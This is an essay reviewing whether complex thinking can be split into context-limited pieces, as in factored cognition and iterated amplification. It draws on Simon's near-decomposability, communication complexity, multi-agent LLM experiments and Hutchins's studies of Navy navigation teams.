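# Distributed Cognition and Collective Intelligence as Evidence on Splitting Thought into Context-Limited Pieces

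## The claim that thinking can be split into small pieces

Factored cognition means solving a hard question by recursively breaking it into small sub-tasks for separate workers, who can be people or AI models. In AI safety research, several proposals for supervising powerful AI systems rely on this idea, and the non-profit Ought made it its main project in 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving difficult problems through "mostly context-free contributions from individual agents who don't know the big picture". The stronger claim behind the project, called the factored cognition hypothesis, is that most complex thinking can be split this way and still achieve what a single thinker with full context would.

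Psychologists, anthropologists and organisation researchers studied how thinking is spread across many people long before anyone proposed doing the same with AI. Their findings are mostly indirect evidence on the hypothesis, because the people they studied nearly always knew what the whole job was.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a town wants to know whether a tram line or an express bus line would cost less over thirty years. One worker receives the question, has fifteen minutes, and can write sub-questions for other workers. Each of those workers sees only one sub-question.

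| What the worker reads | What the worker sends back |
|---|---|
| What does it cost to build an 8 km tram line and buy the trams? | 160 million |
| What does it cost to run such a tram line for a year? | 5 million |
| What does it cost to build an 8 km express bus lane and buy the buses? | 40 million |
| What does it cost to run such a bus line for a year? | 8 million |

The worker with the last question splits it again, asks three more people about drivers' pay, fuel and repairs, gets back 5, 2 and 1 million, and reports the sum, 8 million. The worker at the top then calculates that the tram costs 160 + 30 × 5 = 310 million and the buses cost 40 + 30 × 8 = 280 million, and advises the town to choose the buses and save 30 million.

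The answer may be wrong even though every message in this exchange is correct. Suppose trams last thirty years, buses last only fifteen, and a second bus fleet costs 35 million. The buses then cost 315 million in total, so the tram is cheaper. All four sub-tasks were self-contained, meaning that a worker could solve each without knowing the larger task. The error came from how the task was divided, because no sub-task covered the second fleet. The worker who priced the buses may well have known how long a bus lasts, but had no reason to mention it because the sub-question didn't include the thirty-year period. The worker at the top knew about the thirty years but may have known nothing about buses.

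The scheme that Andreas Stuhlmüller presented for Ought in 2018 works in the same way. A worker opens a "workspace" that holds one question, and can reply, take notes or ask sub-questions, dividing a fixed budget among them. Nothing else passes between workspaces. Workers pass long documents as pointers, which the recipient can open as needed. Without pointers, a question about why a character in a novel crashed the car would have to include the full text of the novel. Each worker has only about fifteen minutes, too little time to build up an understanding that isn't written down. Stuhlmüller pointed out that a tree of these workspaces can run any algorithm. If it fails on some problem, the reason must be that people working in short bursts could not come up with the right procedure. One of his hard cases was an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which a reader normally solves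 with concepts built up over the earlier chapters.

### HCH and iterated amplification

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", takes the scheme to its limit. It is an imagined tree in which a person answers a question by putting sub-questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the tree is one model of a good answer, meaning the answer a person would give after more thought and with more resources. In Ought's version, the person has fifteen minutes and a hundred fast copies, each of whom also has fifteen minutes and a hundred copies, so the third level down holds a million copies.

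Nobody can run a tree like that. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a training method that works one level at a time. A human expert breaks a question into sub-questions, copies of the current model answer them, and the expert combines the replies into an answer. The model then trains to predict that combined answer from the original question alone, and the improved model answers the sub-questions in the next round. At the start its replies are noise, so the expert in effect works alone. Later it can handle simple questions, which lets the expert answer slightly harder ones, and so on. The finished model should approximate an enormous team of copies of the expert, but it contains no tree and may reach its answers in quite different ways.

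Christiano and his co-authors tried this on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program played the human's part, and they acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. For those tasks, they rely on an example and an analogy. The example is the choice between two transit designs, which breaks down into usefulness, cost and risk, then into routes, waiting times and interest rates, with value judgements needed wherever the answers are combined. The analogy is with human organisations, which often do much better than individuals despite losing a good deal to coordination.

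Christiano and colleagues deliberately set a low bar. The team only has to do slightly better than one copy of the model, since training can build on any improvement. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no careers or personal conflicts to manage. The factored cognition hypothesis sets a much higher bar. Stuhlmüller, writing for Ought, asked whether small pieces of work could match what one person can do over time on essentially all important tasks. Evidence that a team does 10% better than one member working alone would support a round of amplification but would be far from settling the hypothesis.

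### Why anyone wants small pieces

Early language models could read only a little text at once, which was a good enough reason to split up their work. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how Wu and colleagues tried in 2021 to summarise whole books with a version of GPT-3 that could read only about 1,500 words at a time. By late 2026, AI agents complete long programming tasks on their own, and that reason mostly no longer applies.

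Part of the claim still holds. Models reason less well as their context, the text they are working from, gets longer, and *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) proposes handing self-contained sub-tasks to sub-agents with fresh, short contexts. Sub-agents have no access to the main context, so the main agent has to copy in whatever each one needs, which increases the total amount of text. *Spine* (2026) reports that the coding agents Codex and Claude Code already offer this kind of delegation, and that splitting work more finely through such calls requires more agent runs and more communication. Limited capacity alone is therefore no reason to split work more finely than necessary.

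The motive for splitting thinking into very small pieces is supervision. A person who cannot judge a long piece of work by a more capable system may still be able to judge each step of it. In a 2022 primer, Ought contrasted systems whose reasoning steps people supervise directly with systems that learn only from their final results, and treated factored cognition as a precondition for the first kind.

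In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute consider the same idea for research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A person would check easier sub-tasks, and those verdicts would be used to judge the main task. They see two problems. First, some sub-tasks still depend on judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts will disagree about them. Splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but nobody yet knows how far that holds. Second, the verdicts are hard to combine. Ten papers may each give evidence that a new model has no hidden aims while all relying on one shared assumption. Anyone who counts them as independent will be far too confident, and a checker who sees only one paper cannot notice the overlap. The second problem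 seems more serious for factored cognition, because making the pieces smaller does not solve it.

Withholding context from workers may also be useful. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) put each sub-question to a model in an isolated context, without the original question or the other sub-questions. According to the paper, a model without information about how its answer will be used has less chance to bias it towards a favoured conclusion. The model that combines the answers can still ignore any that conflict with that conclusion.

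### Labour, knowledge and sight

People discussing teamwork often don't distinguish between dividing labour, dividing knowledge and limiting what each worker may see. Restaurant cooks divide labour, with one making sauces and another cooking fish, but they can all read the order.

Knowledge can be divided even when the task is not. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts from different fields to supervise tasks that are hard to divide, with each expert contributing what their own field allows. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) describe one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. The agents can both know that the question is whether the two connectors match.

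Limiting what each worker sees is a separate step from dividing the task, and the factored cognition hypothesis depends on it. The instructions in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) tell a managing model that its workers will receive neither the original problem nor the other sub-problems. Such workers are context-limited, a term that covers any person or model that sees only its own sub-task and a short message, or works only for a short time. In its early trials, Ought tried capping the minutes per workspace and the number of characters going in and out.

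In most human teams, everyone knows the overall task. A team's success therefore shows that people can divide labour or pool knowledge when they share a view of the goal, but it is much weaker evidence about workers who lack that view. Failures are more informative about such workers, unless they came from something like rank or boredom, which copies of a model might lack.

### Two research fields and their yardsticks

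Distributed cognition is the study of thinking as a process carried out jointly by people, tools and their arrangement. Edwin Hutchins's encyclopedia entry *Cognition, Distributed* gives the field two principles. Researchers should draw the boundary of the thinking system where it leaves the least unexplained, and they should not expect all the thinking to happen inside the head. A process may be spread across the members of a group, across people and objects, or across time. For example, a navigator can find a ship's speed without algebra by laying a ruler across three printed scales, because the designer of the scales did the algebra years earlier. Researchers in this field mostly watch people at work, and sometimes build simulations.

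Collective intelligence research measures how well groups bring scattered knowledge together. *Superminds Test* (2026) summarises the approach as giving groups structured tasks that isolate different levels of ability, rather than watching their social activity from outside. According to the review *Collective intelligence in teams*, many researchers use "collective intelligence" interchangeably with "team synergy" and test for it by comparing a team's performance with that of individuals.

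Comparing a group with one person can mislead. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, imagine that one person pulls 100 kg and a group of four pulls 105. The group has outperformed the individual but clearly falls short of what four people should manage. Researchers therefore usually compare a group with a nominal group, made by pooling the results of people who worked alone. In brainstorming studies, these people write down ideas in separate rooms, and the experimenter merges their lists and removes duplicates. Groups that talk hardly ever produce as many ideas as nominal groups, chiefly because only one person can speak at a time.

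The shortfall between what a group's members could achieve together and what the group achieves is process loss. The psychologist Ivan Steiner introduced the idea in 1972 with only losses in view, in the version that *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* quotes. Hackman and Morris later allowed for gains as well:

actual group performance = group potential − process losses + process gains

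Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck explain that a group's potential performance depends on the task. When members pull weights together, it is the sum of what they can each do. For a problem with one solution, it is the best member's performance, and for climbers roped together, it is the slowest member's speed. Like the climbers, a tree of sub-questions can be limited by its weakest part. If an answer needs twenty pieces, and each is independently right 95% of the time, all twenty are right only about 36% of the time unless somebody catches the errors.

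A group shows weak group advantage when it beats a randomly chosen member of a matched nominal group, whose members work alone, and strong group advantage when it beats the nominal group's best member. *The Task Space* reports an experiment in which 1,231 people worked on 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a random member in 93% of conditions and the best member in 26%. If the members were identical copies of one model, the two measures would differ only through chance variation in the answers.

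Neither measure tests the factored cognition hypothesis directly, because everyone in a nominal group sees the whole problem, and so, usually, does everyone in a group that talks. A direct test would compare many context-limited workers with one thinker who has the full context and plenty of time.

### Four questions for every body of evidence

Because the match is so loose, the details of each study matter more than whether its groups did well. Four questions bring them out:

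1. Who saw the whole?
2. What passed between the parts?
3. Who made the division and joined the results?
4. How were errors caught?

In the tram example, only the worker at the top saw the whole problem. Workers passed each other single numbers. The top worker made the main split and did the final sum, with one further split lower down, and the workers had no way to catch errors. Changing any of these might have saved the answer. For instance, if workers had included a sentence of explanation in their replies, one of them might have mentioned how long a bus lasts.

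Each method is better suited to some of these questions than to others. Fieldworkers can observe work with real consequences and record what people said to one another and how mistakes were discovered. But they study few teams, and they cannot have the same crew enter the same harbour again under the same conditions with information withheld from half its members.

Experimenters can do something close to that, since they decide who sees what and can add a nominal group. To get this control, they use short tasks, usually with strangers, and a result from one task may not carry over to a similar one. In the experiment in *The Task Space*, groups beat the best individual at constructing words but not at writing advertisements, though a standard classification counts both as generating ideas.

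Surveys can cover many more working teams than a fieldworker could follow. Researchers can ask members who knows what and compare their answers with the team's performance, but a correlation doesn't show whether shared knowledge made the team good or success gave its members time to learn about each other. Surveys also record people's impressions of the messages instead of the messages themselves.

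Records of large projects, such as the edit history of an online encyclopedia, keep the changes and often the arguments over them, so a researcher can see who combined the pieces and how long a mistake lasted. They do not show what a contributor had read before making a change, and they do not identify errors that nobody noticed.

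## What the parts must tell each other

The tram calculation went wrong because no message included the life of a bus, a fact about one sub-question that affected the whole answer. Problems differ in how many such connections there are between their parts. The standard account of this difference comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon.

### Two watchmakers

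Simon imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds sub-assemblies of ten parts that hold together by themselves, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but when he answers the phone he loses only the one he is working on.

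Suppose the phone rings with probability 0.01 while either man is adding a part. Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts without a call about 44 times in a million attempts, and Hora gets through ten parts about nine times in ten. An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five. Simon multiplies the ratios:

1/111 × 100/5 × 0.99¹⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/111 × 20 × 20,000 ≈ 4,000

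So Tempus needs roughly 4,000 times as long per watch. This shortcut understates Hora's work a little, because it counts five parts for every attempt when most of his attempts reach the full ten. Counting every part placed gives about 2.3 million placements per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000, which is still enormous. Simon warned against taking the number seriously when he applied the parable to evolution.

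The parable assumes that stable sub-assemblies exist and that Hora, who knows the whole watch, has designed them. It also assumes that joining ten finished units is no harder than joining ten loose parts, and that interruption is the only thing that can go wrong, so Hora never builds a faulty unit into a watch. A worker with fifteen minutes per question is a bit like a watchmaker whose phone is always about to ring, and a written answer is a bit like a sub-assembly, except that an answer can be finished but wrong.

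Another of Simon's examples, about checking, is a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A thief working blindly would need about 50 billion billion tries on average, but only 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting. Simon argues that in problem solving, a partial result that people can recognise as progress plays the role of the stable sub-assembly. Ten thieves would gain from taking one dial each only if the dials clicked, because otherwise none of them could tell when his own dial was right.

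### Rooms and cubicles

A system has what Simon calls near-decomposability when interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. He pictures a perfectly insulated building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles within a room reach the same temperature in hours, while the rooms take days to even out. Each room behaves almost independently over a short period, but over a long one it affects the others only through its average temperature, so an observer then needs only one thermometer per room.

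One number per room is about as short as a message can get, but it was not enough in the tram example, where the total depended on a detail inside one of the "rooms".

Simon says that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, as the building is, but that such systems are common in nature and society, partly because things that form through stable stages form faster. He also admits that complex systems without this structure may escape our notice, because following all their interactions would overload our memory and powers of calculation. That is a reason to be cautious about examples of decomposable thinking, since people naturally choose tasks whose parts they can already see.

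### The price of a handoff

Hora loses nothing when he passes a finished unit to the next stage. For chains of AI agents, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the loss each time a fresh agent takes over from a summary, and compares it with the extra errors a single agent makes as its context lengthens.

In their illustrative example, agents reconcile a ledger, each transaction adds 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the context, and each handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2%. One agent does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions. From 22 onwards, a chain of agents handling one transaction each does better. But handing over after every transaction is wasteful, and for a long ledger the best number of steps per agent is about

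m* = √(2h / λk)

where h is the loss per handoff and λk is the extra loss that each added step causes by lengthening the context. With h = 0.02 and λk = 0.002, that is four or five transactions. If an agent's accuracy doesn't fall as its context grows, the single agent wins at every length.

Anchan and Sen then measured both losses for a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on a real version of the task. They predicted that splitting would start to help at about 10 transactions. It did help at 20, 50 and 100, but they did not test numbers close to 10. Their model also explains how Meyerson and colleagues could split a Towers of Hanoi puzzle into a million single moves without an error. Over a million steps, the loss per handoff has to be around one in a million or less, and Meyerson's agents achieved this by passing on the complete position of the disks each time. Few lines of thought can be described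 completely in so little space.

### How many bits have to pass

Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies how short messages can be when different people hold different parts of the input. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) start with the case where one person holds a string of 0s and 1s and sends a single message to a second person, who holds another string and must answer a question about both. If the question is whether the total number of 1s is even, one bit is enough, however long the strings are. For some other questions, the sender can do no better than to send the entire string.

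Table lookup is one of the hard cases. One agent holds a table of K yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry matters. Suppose the table holder speaks first and always sends fewer than K bits. There are 2ᴷ possible tables and fewer possible messages, so two different tables must produce the same message. If the other agent needs an entry where those tables differ, the answer will be wrong for one of them. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) gives the standard result that the message must still be on the order of K bits even if random choices and occasional errors are allowed. If the other agent asks first, log₂ K bits (rounded up) are enough for the question and one more for the reply. For a table of 1,024 entries, that is 11 bits instead of roughly a thousand.

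In a tree of sub-questions, every exchange starts with a question. This works well for lookup, but less well when each question depends on the previous answer. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, studied questions such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" with the facts spread over many agents. The agents have to find the friend before they can look for the boss. A chain of k such links can need on the order of k messages in sequence, and adding agents doesn't speed this up. Checking whether a long string has an even number of 1s gets faster with more agents, but takes more messages. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, passing the question between agents in steps generally beat a majority vote among agents who each read everything, especially on longer chains. So dividing up the facts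 can beat giving every agent the full context, at least when the model handles long texts poorly and people have designed the procedure for the task.

### Accurate reports that carry no information

Chu and Shen separate three requirements. A message must contain enough information for the joint answer (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant facts (selection), and the receiver must use them correctly (utilization).

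Their example of the two agents and the connectors shows how badly sufficiency can fail. If the order and the delivery are each equally likely to be either of two types, the agent that knows only the order must report a 50% chance of a match, whatever the order was, and so must the agent that knows only the delivery. Both reports are correct, but even together they give no information about whether the delivery matches the order. If the agents exchange the connector types instead, they can tell whether the two match.

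To put a number on this, Chu and Shen score forecasts by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% costs log 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a certain, correct forecast costs nothing. They define the reporting loss as

Δ_P = R*(P*) − R*(U) = I(Y; U | S, P*)

Here Y is the outcome, S is what everyone knows, U is all the private evidence, and P* is the list of probabilities that perfectly accurate agents would report. R* is the lowest expected log loss achievable from S and the information in brackets. The expression on the right is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much someone who already had the shared information and every report could still learn about the outcome from the private evidence. For the connectors, it is 0.69 nats, which is all there was to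 know about the outcome.

In other cases nothing is lost. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not. Three agents each read a private instrument that is right 70% of the time, and all three see a shared inspection that is right 75% of the time. If every reading indicates a fault, each agent should report 87.5%, or odds of 7 to 1. Multiplying the three odds gives 343 to 1, which counts the shared inspection three times. Dividing twice by the inspection's own odds of 3 to 1 leaves about 38 to 1, or 97%, which is what someone who had seen all four readings would conclude. This works because the instruments err independently and the combiner knows what evidence the agents shared. In the example from Bowkis and colleagues, the reader of ten safety papers didn't know what evidence the papers shared.

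Chu and Shen tested a fuller version of the connector task, in which capacity and temperature ratings also had to meet the order's requirements. Pooling probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a final model gave it in all 60. If a higher rating always meets a lower requirement, only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so always answering "no match" would be right about as often as pooling was. The probabilities from both Qwen models were already exact, so better estimates could not have helped. In a separate task with nine levels of reporting loss, the formula predicted the measured penalty for the larger Qwen model to within 0.02 nats.

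### Picking the facts and using them

Chu and Shen used the lookup problem to test selection. One agent held a repair manual with 16 or 64 entries, another knew the error code, and their messages could total at most 64 tokens. When the manual holder had to send entries without knowing the code, the final model answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the other agent sent the code first, it answered all 100 correctly. Both methods also scored 100 when every agent knew the code from the start, which confirms that the difference arose because the manual holder didn't know which entry was needed.

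Writing the manual as a compact string of hexadecimal digits also closed the gap. The whole manual then fitted into 64 tokens, and asking first no longer had any advantage. But compact messages can be hard to read. With a manual of 1,024 entries and a limit of 256 tokens, the larger Qwen model received the complete table every time but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 when given eight times as much room to reason.

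The instructions given to agents can also cause errors. In the connector task, agents that took turns to speak got only 50 or 53 of 60 cases right, depending on the model. The instructions advised the first speaker to send at most two facts, although three were needed and would have fitted. In every wrong case, a needed fact had been left out. In the lookup task, a smaller model, Gemma, often left out the question, and asking first then did no better than sending entries blindly (35 of 50 correct against 37). Human groups also leave out needed facts in hidden-profile experiments, where members can identify the right option only by pooling their private facts.

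These are small, artificial tests. The answers are yes or no, the probabilities are known, and software copied the chosen facts into the messages, so senders could not distort them. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, far below the best systems of late 2026, and stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes in picking and using facts. But they would do no better with the two 50% reports, because they could not recover the information that the message format left out. The tests don't show how often real questions resemble the connectors rather than the independent instruments.

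### Dividing with the combiner in mind

An interface is the agreed information that passes between two parts, which lets people work on each part without knowing how the other works inside. Software engineers design their interfaces deliberately. In a tree of sub-questions, whoever writes a sub-question sets the interface, usually in a few words.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, show how much can depend on that choice. In a simple case of their result, a coordinator must find out whether two service providers are free in the same slot. Each provider has one free slot out of a hundred, numbered 00 to 99, and may send the coordinator a single digit. If both send the tens digit and the digits agree, ten slots remain possible and the coordinator may need ten further checks. If one sends the tens digit and the other sends the units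 digit, only one slot remains possible, and two checks always establish whether both are free then. All these messages are equally short and accurate. Which pair is better on average also depends on how often the slots match, since two different tens digits rule out a match at once. Neither provider could work out from its own calendar which pair is better.

Summaries raise a less tidy version of the same difficulty. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied agents that had correctly found an unmet condition that should have blocked an action. Passing the block on directly preserved it every time, but summaries and plans repeatedly turned it into a caveat that the next agent could acknowledge and set aside. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traced most of the loss in chains of agents to summarising earlier summaries, and removed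 that loss by having each agent write from the original record. The same loss could occur in a deep tree of sub-questions, where most answers are built on other answers.

Ought's pointers would let a worker near the top go back to the record. But the worker would first have to suspect that something is missing, and a reply of "8 million" gives no hint that the buses will need replacing.

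## Fieldwork on ship navigation teams and airline crews

In the 1980s Edwin Hutchins watched a US Navy navigation team that located its ship every few minutes, even though its members passed each other little more than three-digit numbers. The work looks much like factored cognition, except that everyone on the team knew what the numbers were for and most of them could hear one another.

Hutchins was a civilian psychologist at a Navy research centre in San Diego and had navigated racing yachts. He went aboard ship to study how individuals think at work. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), his book on the project, he writes that he didn't see how much of the thinking was spread across people until after his first study period at sea. Most of the book concerns one helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau*.

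### One position fix

On the open sea, one person usually navigates. Close to land, the calculations can become too much for one person, and a team takes over, as Hutchins explains in *Learning to navigate* (1993). Up to ten people then repeat the same routine, usually every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996) includes a short summary of the book.

The plotter, who works at the chart, has already estimated where the ship will be at the next fix and chosen three landmarks that should be visible from there. A recorder on the bridge uses a shared telephone circuit to tell two bearing takers which landmarks to find. One bearing taker stands on each wing, an open platform at the side of the bridge. At the recorder's signal, they point telescopic sights at the landmarks and read off the bearings, which are directions in degrees clockwise from north. The sights take north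 from the ship's gyrocompass. The bearing takers report the bearings by phone, and the recorder logs each one and says it aloud.

The plotter sets the number on a one-armed protractor called a hoey, lays the arm across the landmark on the chart, and draws a line. The ship must be somewhere on that line. A second line crosses the first at the ship's position, and a third line checks the result. Since no reading is perfect, the three lines form a small triangle. A large triangle means something has gone wrong. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, which the team can compare with the chart. The plotter then extends the ship's track to estimate the next position, and the cycle starts again.

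Hutchins describes this as a computation in which information moves from one medium to the next:

| Form of the information | Who produces it | Who else can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark lined up with a degree scale | Bearing taker | Nobody |
| Spoken number on the telephone circuit | Bearing taker | Everyone on the circuit |
| Number in the log, repeated aloud | Recorder | People near the chart table |
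| Angle on the hoey | Plotter | People at the chart table |
| Line on the chart | Plotter | People at the chart table, then or later |

The three-minute interval also makes the ship's speed easy to calculate. A nautical mile is very nearly 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship's speed in knots (nautical miles per hour) equals the number of hundreds of yards it covers in three minutes. *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight* (Hutchins, 2010) gives an example in which two fixes are 1,500 yards apart. The navigator spans the gap with dividers, carries them to the yard scale, reads 1500 and ignores the last two zeros to get a speed of 15 knots. Hutchins notes that virtually all navigators can use this rule but few know why it works.

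### The same job at three levels

The vision scientist David Marr proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels, and Hutchins applied them to the *Palau*. The computational level covers what the system works out and why the answer follows. Each observation placed the ship somewhere on a line, so the ship had to be where the lines crossed. The level of representation and algorithm covers the form of the information and the order of the steps, such as three-digit bearings that become pencil lines. The level of implementation covers the physical things that carry out the steps, here sailors, sights, telephones and paper.

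Hutchins argues that a single description at the computational level fits every technical tradition of navigation. Micronesian navigators differ from those of the US Navy only at the lower two levels. They use no charts and track their progress by watching an island beside their route against the movement of the sun and stars, or by imagining an island if none is in sight.

The computational level also explains why such short messages are enough. The bearing of a lighthouse doesn't depend on the bearing of a water tower, so the bearing takers can work without consulting each other. In Simon's terms, the problem is nearly decomposable. The parts depend on each other mainly in timing, because the ship keeps moving and all three bearings must be taken at the same moment. At ten knots a ship covers between five and six yards a second, so the bearing of a landmark 1,000 yards directly off its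 side changes by about one degree every three seconds. The bearing of a landmark straight ahead hardly changes.

Someone working alone can deal with this by taking the fastest-changing bearing at the exact moment of the fix. Hutchins describes how the team struggled to turn the same idea into instructions for two people who had to take turns on the telephone. Splitting the job had created a problem that a lone navigator wouldn't have had. The two people didn't have to report the bearings in the order they took them, but the crew failed to separate the two orders.

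Nobody on the *Palau* had to work out how to divide up navigation. Keller and Bazerman point out that seafarers developed its tools and procedures over tens of centuries, and by the 1980s the Navy had written the roles into its regulations and training. A worker with fifteen minutes to split an unfamiliar question has no ready-made division to follow. So the ship is good evidence that people can carry out a well-designed division of thinking, but much weaker evidence that they can invent one on demand.

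*The American Practical Navigator*, a standard manual, says that civilian navigators often take and plot the bearings themselves and skip steps that a military team would carry out. One person can therefore do the whole calculation, at least when there is enough time. But Hutchins did not measure whether the team's fixes were better or worse than those of a lone navigator who had fewer fixes to make, which is the comparison needed to test the factored cognition hypothesis.

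### Many errors, nearly all of them caught

In *Learning from Error*, which draws on notes and recordings from several Navy ships, Seifert and Hutchins found that navigation teams made errors at surprisingly high rates. The teams detected and corrected virtually all of these errors themselves, and an observer who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected that there were many. Seifert and Hutchins give no figures, and "virtually all" may be somewhat generous, since their account would omit any mistake that both the crew and the researchers overlooked.

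They list what a person needs to catch an error: access to the error or some trace of it, knowledge of what should have happened, attention to spare, and a suitable perspective. On the ship, people had access because they could overhear each other. Team members caught many errors simply by monitoring the people around them, and each sailor seemed to feel responsible for every part of the work he could contribute to. But people who can hear everything are also easier to distract. Hutchins's computer simulations of communicating groups also led him to conclude that more communication is not always better.

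New sailors gathered data, for instance by taking bearings, and moved on to processing it as they gained experience, so their careers followed the same path as the information. Whoever received a wrong number had therefore usually done the job that produced it and knew enough to guess how the mistake had happened. Seifert and Hutchins doubt that anyone planned this arrangement. Senior sailors could also step in for junior ones. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, quotes his view that this spread of knowledge "makes the system very robust in the face of individual component failure".

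One incident shows how much a checker may need to know. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour, someone asked a novice how far west it could continue and still be back by four o'clock. The novice measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked off four such lengths from the harbour. A more experienced sailor saw at once that the ship couldn't reach that mark and return by four. If the ship was one hour from the harbour, it had three hours to spare and could go west for another hour and a half before turning round. The novice had measured accurately but answered a different question, so a checker who received only the measurement would have found no error.

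A heavy workload causes more errors and leaves the team less time to notice them. Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the work without doing any of it. This keeps some attention free for checking, but it leaves one fewer person to do the work, and the evaluator often notices an error later than someone involved in the calculation would have.

The findings on perspective are the most worrying for factored cognition. Bearing takers often behaved as "meter readers". They knew what the numbers were for, but their task never required them to think of a number as a direction, and they passed on readings that they could have recognised as implausible. If people who know the purpose of their work can lose sight of it, workers who never learn the purpose will surely catch fewer such errors. Seifert and Hutchins suggested putting a full 360-degree display on the sight so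 that bearing takers would think about where they were pointing, but noted that someone who expects a certain reading may be more likely to see it. Researchers who put sub-questions to a language model in isolation have the same worry about bias.

The plotter, by contrast, had to turn each number back into a direction, and so noticed errors that the bearing takers had missed. The third line was there to expose such errors. A combiner can make up for unreflective workers if the method of combining exposes their mistakes, but that requires redundant information, which the tram calculation lacked.

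All the teams Seifert and Hutchins observed did their job satisfactorily. Their explanation of why the errors got caught is plausible, but without failing teams for comparison, they could not test which parts of it mattered. Some of the safety may also have come from outside the team. In the gCaptain forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a former sailor confirms Hutchins's account from his own experience on Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987, and adds that a separate team plotted the position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and a back-up.

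### After the gyrocompass failed

Hutchins happened to be filming on the bridge of a large ship when its main gyrocompass failed in the entrance to a narrow channel. The bearing takers could now measure a landmark's direction only relative to the ship's bow. To get a bearing from true north, the crew had to add up four numbers:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

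The compass heading came from a magnetic compass. Variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north in the area. Deviation is the error that the ship's own magnetism causes in the compass. Deviation changes with the heading, and the crew had a table of its values next to the compass.

The crew left deviation out of the sum. By Hutchins's count, they plotted 38 lines of position, using various versions of the sum, before anyone noticed. That is enough for more than twelve fixes at three lines each. The missing term was three degrees, which moves a line by about 200 yards if the landmark is two nautical miles away. All navigators know about deviation, so the crew had the information.

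The large triangle showed that there was an error, but not what it was. An equal error in all three bearings turns each line about a different landmark, which normally pulls the lines apart unless the ship and the three landmarks all lie on one circle. The plotter, swearing at the size of the triangles, tried to work out which line was off, when in fact all three were off by the same amount. He checked them one at a time, testing at least one possible cause of error for each, and found nothing.

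He then moved the hoey on the chart to see what would make the triangle smaller. The first two lines each needed a slight clockwise turn. As he began to set the third bearing, he stopped, went to read the deviation table, and came back saying "add three to everything". Adding three degrees to each bearing made the triangle small again.

Hutchins admits that his 1995 analysis, which followed information from one medium to another, did not explain how the plotter made this discovery. He later proposed that the feeling of turning the arm clockwise combined with the sight of the degree scale to suggest a slightly larger number, though he marks parts of this explanation as speculation. Whether or not it is right, the plotter had all three lines in front of him and could try out changes to them together. Workers who each received one line to check might have found the mistake by questioning the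 formula, but the plotter had not questioned it when he checked the lines one by one.

The crew also had to divide up the extra arithmetic. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes how the team searched rather chaotically through different ways of doing the sum and sharing it out before settling into a stable new arrangement. The result looked like something a good designer might have produced. Some of it did come from conscious reflection, but the division of labour arose without it, as individuals adapted to what seemed to be the demands of their own part of the job. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of the people in it did.

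The sum shows how this could happen. While the ship holds its course, the first three terms are the same for every landmark. Working out three bearings separately takes nine additions, but adding up the shared terms once and then adding each relative bearing takes five. A sailor who is handed the shared total will add the next number to it, which saves the team work even if he doesn't understand the whole scheme.

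This is some of the more encouraging fieldwork for decomposition because it suggests that a good division can emerge without a planner who understands everything. But conditions were favourable, since the sailors repeated one calculation dozens of times with the same colleagues and saw the effect of each change within minutes. A worker in a tree of sub-questions may handle a question only once and get no feedback on the answer. The search for a good division was also slow for a ship in a narrow channel, and the crew lacked good position fixes during it.

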